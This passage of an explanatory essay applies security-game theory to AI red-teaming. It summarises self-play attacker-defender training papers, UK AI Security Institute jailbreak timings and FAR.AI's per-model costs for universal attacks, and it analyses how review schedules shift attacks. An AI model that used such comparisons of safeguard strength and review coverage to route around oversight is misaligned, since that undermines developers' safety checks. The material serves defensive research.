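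Some analysts infer the payoffs from the players' behaviour. Attack shares of 2/7 and 5/7 imply guard effects in the ratio 5 to 2, but effects of 10 and 4 fit just as well as 5 and 2. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) therefore estimates the whole set of payoff tables consistent with the observed play. Even this can require unlimited data, because the analyst must first learn which options the players use, and one they use very rarely may never appear in the records.

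### Players who disagree about the payoffs

When the players themselves act on estimates, the payoffs they expect may not sum to zero, even if the true payoffs do. Suppose hardening has cut type 1's unguarded success rate to 0.36, and the defender knows this but the attacker still believes it is 0.40. In that cell the attacker expects to gain 0.40 and the defender expects to lose 0.36, so a single number cannot represent both expectations.

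When the players' estimates differ, the attack share depends on what each player thinks the other believes. If they know each other's estimates and still disagree, the own-payoff results apply, so the defender's estimates determine the attack share and the attacker's determine the guarding probability. If each wrongly assumes that the other agrees, each solves the zero-sum game using their own estimates and plays their side of that solution.

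| Who knows about the hardening | What each assumes about the other | Attack share of type 1 | Probability of guarding against type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Same estimates | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Both | Same estimates | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Defender only | Knows the other's estimates | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Defender only | Wrongly assumes agreement | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Attacker only | Knows the other's estimates | 0.67 | 0.81 |
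| Attacker only | Wrongly assumes agreement | 0.77 | 0.83 |

A secret improvement by the defender falls in the fourth row. The attacker has no reason to change anything, so the attack share stays the same while the guard moves. The share rises only if the attacker knows about the hardening or knows that the defender believes in it.

The attacker's guarantee of v − 2e and the defender's matching guarantee still hold when the players disagree about the payoffs, because neither depends on what the opponent does.

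### How private differences produce mixed play

Osborne conceded that players in a mixed equilibrium have no positive incentive to keep to their probabilities. In 1973 John Harsanyi showed that this difficulty disappears if each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways the opponent cannot see. Each player then almost always has a single best choice, but that choice looks random to the opponent. As the variation shrinks to zero, the frequencies of the choices approach the probabilities in the mixed equilibrium. This result, called purification, holds for almost all games.

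In the original two-target game, suppose that the attacker gets a private bonus s for attacking target 1, and the defender a private bonus t for guarding it. Each bonus is equally likely to take any value from −A to A, independently of the other, and both players know A. If the defender guards target 1 with overall probability q, the attacker prefers target 1 when

10 − 10q + s > 2 + 4q,

that is, when s exceeds 14q − 8. If target 1's overall attack share is p, the defender guards it when t exceeds 4 − 14p. Working out how often each of these happens and solving the two equations together gives

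p = (A² + A + 28)/(2A² + 98).

When A is 1, p is 0.30 and q is 0.60. An attacker attacks target 1 if its bonus is above 0.4 and target 2 if its bonus is smaller, so no attacker randomises. As A approaches 0, p approaches 28/98, the familiar 2/7.

The same method can test whether hardening still has its effect when the payoffs are only estimated. The table gives the results after a lock cuts target 1's unguarded payoff from 10 to 4.

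| Largest private bonus A | Attack share before the lock | Attack share after the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.286 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.441 |
| 2 | 0.321 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.392 | 0.378 |

The prediction holds when private differences are small but reverses when they are large, because many players then choose according to their own circumstances and respond only weakly to the payoffs they share. Frequent mistakes had a similar effect in quantal response equilibrium.

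Harsanyi's proof requires the private differences to be independent between players. Two players who estimate the payoffs from the same published data would share some of their errors, so the result does not directly apply to them.

### Choosing a defence under uncertainty

A defender who only wants to limit losses may not need to forecast the attack shares. In a zero-sum game, the defender can set every payoff to the upper end of its interval and solve the resulting table. Since lower payoffs never help the attacker, the resulting guarantee holds for every table within the intervals. With 200 trials per cell in the success-rate example, the defender would guard against type 1 with probability 0.84, and its expected loss would be at most 0.38, provided that all four true rates lie inside their intervals. Allowing for uncertainty raises this limit by about 0.06 from the estimated value of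 0.317 and barely changes the defender's strategy.

*A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) models an attacker who chooses a path through a telecommunications network when the designer does not know exactly how exploitable each component is. Protecting against every possibility within the stated limits amounts to adding each path's largest credible margin of error to the logarithm of its estimated yield.

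In security games that are not zero-sum, the defender can benefit from knowing what the attacker wants, so these games need a different method. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, assume that the defender knows its own losses but knows each of the attacker's payoffs only to within an interval. The defender commits to a probability of guarding each target, and the attacker can observe these probabilities. The potential attack set contains every target that could then be the attacker's best choice for some payoffs within the intervals. The defender chooses the probabilities that minimise its worst loss across this set. Their algorithm finds a solution quickly even for very large games.

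Using intervals raises the defender's loss in the earlier example of the till and the server room. There the defender visibly guarded the till slightly less than 4/7 of the time, so that the thief always chose it, and lost about 1.71. If each of the thief's four payoffs could be up to 1 higher or lower than the defender thinks, the defender must guard the till less than 3/7 of the time to be sure that the thief still prefers it. This raises the expected loss to about 2.29, which is still far better than the result of ignoring the thief's preferences, when the defender could guarantee only that the loss would be no more than 10. The method guarantees a limit on the defender's loss and predicts which targets an attacker might choose, but not how often the attacker would choose each one.

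*Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) argues that preparing for the worst case can be too cautious. In its example, one guard protects three targets, and the defender's payoffs are as follows.

| | Attacked while guarded | Attacked while unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | −6 | −7 |
| Target 2 | 5 | −6 |
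| Target 3 | 3 | −5 |

The defender knows very little about what the attacker wants. A defender who prepares for the worst case, an attack on target 1, keeps the guard there all the time, although this improves the outcome by only 1. If the attacker turns out to want target 2, the defender gets −6 but could have had 5, and the difference of 11 is the defender's regret. Nguyen and colleagues instead choose the probabilities that make the largest possible regret as small as possible. The guard then spends 34 per cent of the time at target 1, 44 per cent at target 2 and 22 per cent at target 3, and the regret is at most 6.2.

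In a zero-sum game, uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs is also uncertainty about the defender's losses. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes ARROW, an algorithm that minimises regret under this uncertainty in games about protecting natural resources such as wildlife. ARROW also allows for attackers who do not always choose their best option.

Both criteria become harder to apply when several defenders protect different targets. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) points out that no single case is worst for every defender, since the worst attack for one may leave another unharmed.

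When the remaining regret is too large, the defender can seek better estimates. Nguyen and colleagues propose asking experts about the payoffs that most affect the decision, because narrowing the other intervals often leaves the regret unchanged.

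## Applying the result to the red-teaming of AI systems

In red-teaming, authorised testers look for inputs that make a system fail, so that its developer can fix the weakness before anyone exploits it. Here the system is a language model, a program that answers written requests, called prompts. Developers add safeguards to stop the model from helping with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

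The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how testers at this government body pose as attackers and try to extract answers from AI systems that break a company's policies. A successful attack is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of malicious requests. The testers share their findings with the company, which tries to fix the problem, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

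Each fix hardens the system against some type of attack. The earlier results predict attackers' responses only if the system's defences behave like the guard in a security game, and many defences do not.

### Whose effort

"Attacker effort" can mean three things in red-teaming, one of which is how real adversaries divide their attempts among types of attack. If they and the defender play an equilibrium, their attack shares follow from the payoffs in the usual way.

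"The attacker" can also mean a simulated adversary, which is a language model that researchers train to write prompts that get past the safeguards. If training reaches an equilibrium, this model's attack shares are also equilibrium quantities. But they are equilibrium quantities of the simulated game, and they match the shares of real attackers only if the simulated payoffs match the real ones.

Finally, it can mean how testers should divide their time. The game's equilibrium does not determine this, because testers gain nothing from a harmful answer in itself. Their time is best spent where it is most likely to reveal a serious unknown failure, so the right division depends on what they have already learned. A type of attack that real adversaries use every day may need little more testing if the developer already understands it well.

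### Four games between language models

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early game of this kind, the Red Teaming Game. A "red team" model converses with a "blue team" model over several rounds. The red team tries to draw toxic replies from the blue team, which tries to stay harmless and helpful.

Ma and colleagues build up a population of strategies and simulate conversations between them to form an empirical game. They solve this game approximately, partly by fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly responds to the opponent's past choices. The solution is a mixed strategy over the population.

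This method was developed because an attacker that trains against a fixed defender tends to repeat itself. In one example, 54.7 per cent of such an attacker's prompts were about stealing and 23.1 per cent were about killing. The attacker in the security game should behave similarly when the guard does not move, because it then has no reason to use anything but its best option.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes prompts as the attacker and answers them as the defender. An automated judge gives each exchange a score between −1 and 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower, so the core of the game is zero-sum. Liu and colleagues prove that, if refusing to answer scores exactly zero, the defender's response to any prompt in equilibrium scores at least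 zero, which they count as safe.

Training uses a more detailed score. A defender that refused everything would be safe but useless, so the attacker also sends disguised harmless requests and wins if the defender refuses them. Both roles earn a bonus for following the required format, and the attacker earns another for keeping the original request's intent. The resulting attacks were 17.8 per cent more diverse, on a measure of similarity in meaning, than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The training also reduced the success rate of attacks on existing models by up to 95 per cent.

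Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use separate models for the attacker and defender because, they argue, opposite goals give a single model conflicting training signals. They hold one model fixed while training the other, then switch. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus a bonus for following the required format. Their solution concept is subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best available answer to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

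Wen and colleagues claim a stronger safety guarantee than Liu and colleagues do for prompts that the attacker doesn't use in equilibrium. In an ordinary equilibrium of the zero-sum game, the defender's answers to any prompt must score at least zero on average, or the attacker would switch to that prompt. But the defender could still answer an unused prompt harmfully half the time, scoring −0.5, and very well the other half, scoring 0.5. Subgame perfection rules this out if the defender always has a safe answer available. Both guarantees depend on the judge's accuracy, and both groups acknowledge that real training only approximates the equilibrium.

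Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to making the game zero-sum. If the attacker wins whenever the defender's answer is bad, it can win by provoking gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. In their game, AdvGame, the attacker wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it can't win by provoking gibberish, which does neither. The researchers have the judge compare pairs of answers, arguing that language models are better at choosing between two answers than at scoring one.

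AdvGame also penalises each model for differing too much from a reference model. Paulus and colleagues show that the game has exactly one equilibrium with this penalty.

| Game | Order of moves | Payoffs | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Alternating messages over several rounds | Opposed on toxicity, but the defender must also be helpful | Approximate equilibrium between populations of strategies |
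| Liu and colleagues | Attacker, then defender | Zero-sum, plus bonuses for format and intent | Nash equilibrium |
| Wen and colleagues | Attacker, then defender | Zero-sum, plus a format bonus for the attacker | Subgame perfect equilibrium |
| Paulus and colleagues | Attacker, then defender | Not zero-sum | Unique Nash equilibrium |

### A defender who sees the attack first

In the last three games, the defender reads the prompt before answering it, whereas the guard in the two-target game has to act before seeing the attack. If the guard could see each attack coming and always arrive in time, every target would in effect have its own guard and, as before, a better lock at target 1 would change nothing.

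A language model that answers each prompt in the best available way likewise has no defensive resources to move between attack types. Paulus and colleagues observe that the defender's best answers do not depend on how often the attacker sends each prompt. These answers therefore stay the same when attacks shift, and the strategic effect that could draw attacks towards a hardened type disappears.

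AdvGame penalises the attacker for departing from a reference model, which leads to a version of the logit formula from quantal response equilibrium. The attacker sends each prompt with a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times e^(R/β), where R is the attacker's expected reward from the prompt and β is the size of the penalty. If hardening lowers R for one type of attack and leaves it unchanged for the rest, that type's share of attacks must fall.

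The two zero-sum games do not necessarily predict attack shares. At the equilibrium described in their theorems, every harmful prompt gets a safe answer. If those answers all score the same, the attacker is indifferent among harmful prompts and can divide its attacks in any way. The equilibrium therefore cannot be used to forecast what attackers will do, although this is not a flaw in a method for training a safer defender.

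The attackers in these three games also do not choose their topics freely. They rewrite requests from a dataset, so the researchers' choice of dataset largely determines how many attacks concern cyberattacks or weapons. If the attackers changed their attacks after hardening, they would mainly change how they phrase requests.

The greater diversity of attacks that Liu and colleagues found is not strong evidence of a mixed equilibrium either. An attacker facing a defender that keeps adapting could produce varied attacks by mixing them in stable proportions, or by dropping each one as soon as the defender learns to resist it. The second pattern is the endless cycle that pure strategies produce in the two-target game.

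### Checking the conditions

The surprising prediction that attacks shift towards a hardened type holds only under several conditions. The table shows whether each game meets them, and includes the additional case of a company whose human reviewers can read only some of the conversations with its model.

| Condition | Ma and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues | Limited human review |
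|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender chooses before seeing the attack | Yes, between populations | No | No | No | Yes |
| Defence is scarce and can move | Yes, between populations | No | No | No | Yes |
| All attack types stay in use | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Yes, because of the penalty | Sometimes |
| Damage matches the attacker's gain | Partly | Yes, apart from bonuses | Yes, apart from a bonus | No | Sometimes |
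| Payoffs are known | Estimated | Set by the judge | Set by the judge | Set by the judge | Estimated |

Human reviewers must decide in advance which kinds of conversation to read, and attackers usually cannot see that decision. If attackers learned it, the theory would no longer determine their attack shares, as in the games with surveillance.

Unlike reviewers' limited time, a model's trained safeguards apply in every conversation at once, so a company need not withdraw them from one type of attack to use them against another. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses automated classifiers to flag abuse, along with offline detection. Classifiers can check every conversation too, but following up suspicious cases may take reviewers'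 time.

One way automated safeguards could still be scarce is through training. The defender in these games trains on whatever attacks it receives, and a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts. If the model's resistance to one type of attack faded while it trained on another, training would act like a guard who moves slowly between targets, leaving one less protected while covering another.

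A company is also limited by how many harmless requests it is willing to refuse by mistake. If that number is fixed, the company might relax its filter for a well-defended type of attack and tighten it for another. The UK AI Security Institute notes that harmful subjects with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because a strict filter on them refuses fewer harmless requests.

For the result to apply, attackers must also be willing to switch between types. Someone who wants help with a computer intrusion may have no use for advice on making a poison, however easy it is to obtain. If the types attract different attackers in this way, hardening one changes how many people attempt it but doesn't move anyone to the other. Attackers are more likely to switch between different ways of seeking the same information.

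The condition on damage fails if an answer is worth little to the person who obtains it but does great harm to the company or the public. The bonuses added to the zero-sum games weaken the prediction less. The attacker's bonuses for format and intent depend only on the prompt it writes, so, like the fixed costs and bonuses in the earlier examples, they leave the game equivalent to a zero-sum one.

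We know the payoffs when we predict the behaviour of a simulated attacker, because its payoff is the judge's score, even when the judge is wrong. The same score only estimates a real attacker's payoff.

### Two attack types with and without reviewers

Suppose a company's model faces two types of attack, A and B, that serve the same purpose. Without human review, attempts of type A succeed 40 per cent of the time and attempts of type B 20 per cent. Each success gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the company a payoff of −1. The company then trains the model to resist type A, which cuts that type's success rate to 10 per cent.

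If this training is the only defence, an attacker who knows the success rates switches entirely from type A to type B after the change. An attacker who follows the logit formula switches only partly. With a penalty β of 0.1 and a reference model that uses both types equally, type A's share falls from 88 to 27 per cent.

Now suppose the company also has a review team, which can watch for only one type of attack at a time. The team stops three quarters of the attacks of that type that would otherwise succeed. The table gives the success rates.

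| | Team reviews type A | Team reviews type B |
|---|---|---|
| Type A, before training | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Type A, after training | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| Type B | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Before the training, the team's guard effect is 0.30 for type A and 0.15 for type B. Attack shares are inversely proportional to guard effects, so a third of the attacks are of type A. The team spends seven ninths of its time on type A, and one attack in six succeeds.

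The training lowers type A's guard effect to 0.075, because there are fewer successful attacks for the team to stop. In the new equilibrium, type A's share of attacks doubles to two thirds. The team spends only two ninths of its time on type A, and one attack in twelve succeeds.

| Defence | Type A's share before | Type A's share after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
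| Training only | 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Training, with a review schedule that stays the same | 1/3 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Training, with a review schedule that adjusts | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

The direction of the shift depends on whether the review team changes its schedule, just as it depended on whether the guard moved in the two-target game. If the team keeps its old schedule, the company gains nothing from the training.

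Even if the team adjusts, someone who looked only at type A would see no progress. About 5.6 of every 100 attacks succeed through type A, both before and after the training. The whole improvement comes from type B, where successes fall from 11.1 to 2.8.

The result holds only while type A is worth attempting. If training pushed type A's success rate below 5 per cent, attackers would abandon it, because type B succeeds that often even under constant review. The result also depends on the kind of hardening. If the company left the model alone and taught reviewers to stop every type A attack, the guard effect would rise to 0.40 and type A's share would fall from 33 to 27 per cent.

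Unequal damage changes the size of the shift. Suppose a successful attack of type A does ten times as much damage, while the attacker still values both types equally. Type A's share is then 4.8 per cent before the training, because the company would review type A all the time if the share were any higher. The share rises to 16.7 per cent after the training.

### What a fall in attacks can show

Suppose that a company hardens its system against type A and then records fewer attempts of that type. We would expect this drop if the system relied on trained safeguards alone, but also if reviewers had not yet moved, if the hardening made review more effective, or if type A had become too unrewarding to attempt. The drop alone does not refute the equilibrium prediction or show that the company is safer.

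The success rates of the two types are more informative than their shares. In a fully mixed equilibrium the two rates must be equal, like a tennis server's win rates on serves to the left and right. In the example, both are 8.3 per cent once the review team has adjusted its schedule. If the team keeps its old schedule, the rates are 4.2 per cent for type A and 16.7 per cent for type B, so the team should spend more time on type B.

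The company's records may not show this, because hardly anyone would still be attempting type A. Red-teamers can measure the success rates that real attackers face by trying both types against the live system, with the reviewers at work and unaware of the test. A test of the model alone would give 10 and 20 per cent and would leave out the reviewers' contribution.

The company should count total attempts as well as each type's share. If type A's share stays the same while the total falls, attackers may have given up or gone elsewhere. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares the safeguards of four leading models and finds large differences in how much it costs to break them. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model can try another. No company can move its reviewers to a competitor's system, so the direct effect should shift attacks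 to the weaker model. However, the leaderboard measures the cost of attacks, not where real attackers go.

The recorded share of the hardened type can also rise even if attackers have changed nothing, because a new classifier may recognise attempts that nobody counted before.

### How long experts take to find a failure

The UK AI Security Institute measured how long expert testers needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The testers broke the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known attack. For the later model, they needed more than seven hours and a new attack. The UK government described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

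That figure concerns one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who heads the institute's red team, compares subjects on a single model. His team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the difference to companies' targeted investment. He also found that the time varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

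More recent figures also vary widely. In 2026, the institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for malicious cyber requests, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version.

FAR.AI measured how much money it takes to find a universal attack, rather than how much time. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. For each model, it combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal attack cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it puts the cost for those models above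 $14,200.

These measurements cover the effort an attack requires but not the effort real attackers make, and in the contest model the two can move in opposite directions. The institute's testers kept going for seven hours because finding a failure was their job, but another attacker might have stopped after an hour. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

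The measurements also do not directly show attack shares. If attackers did not care which subject they got help with, nearly all of them would choose the less protected subjects because of the gap between five hours and 10 minutes. Those who still attempt the protected one presumably want that information specifically, so the two-target game does not describe their choice.

### Where testers should spend their time

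A calculation shows why testers should not copy the attackers' shares. Suppose each of two attack types has a 50 per cent chance of containing one undiscovered failure. If the failure exists, an hour of testing has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. The first hour spent on either type therefore has a 5 per cent chance of finding a failure.

Now suppose testers have spent 20 hours on type A without finding anything. The chance that type A still contains a failure has dropped to about 11 per cent, and the next hour has only a 1.1 per cent chance of finding one. An hour on the untested type B still has a 5 per cent chance of finding one. Even if two thirds of real attacks are of type A, the testers should switch to type B unless a failure in type A would be at least 4.6 times as harmful as one in type B.

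Hardening changes this calculation because a new safeguard can introduce new failures. The earlier 20 hours of testing are then weaker evidence about the current system, and the testers may have good reason to return to the hardened type regardless of what attackers are doing.

Failures also become harder to find. If a system has a 50 per cent chance of containing a failure, and each hour of testing has a 2 per cent chance of finding one that exists, then after 20 hours of finding nothing the chance that a failure remains is still 40 per cent. Testers therefore need to search a well-defended system for longer before finding nothing is strong evidence that it is safe. In the institute's comparison, a team that stopped testing the second model after six hours would have reported no universal jailbreak.

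Automated search makes longer tests practical. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety testing, reports using more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in units of one standard chip, to look for universal jailbreaks. Simulated attackers can also help, and Paulus and colleagues propose using theirs to test other models. For this purpose, an attacker that tries many different attacks is more useful than one that uses each attack as often as real adversaries do, because testers also need to find failures that nobody has exploited yet.
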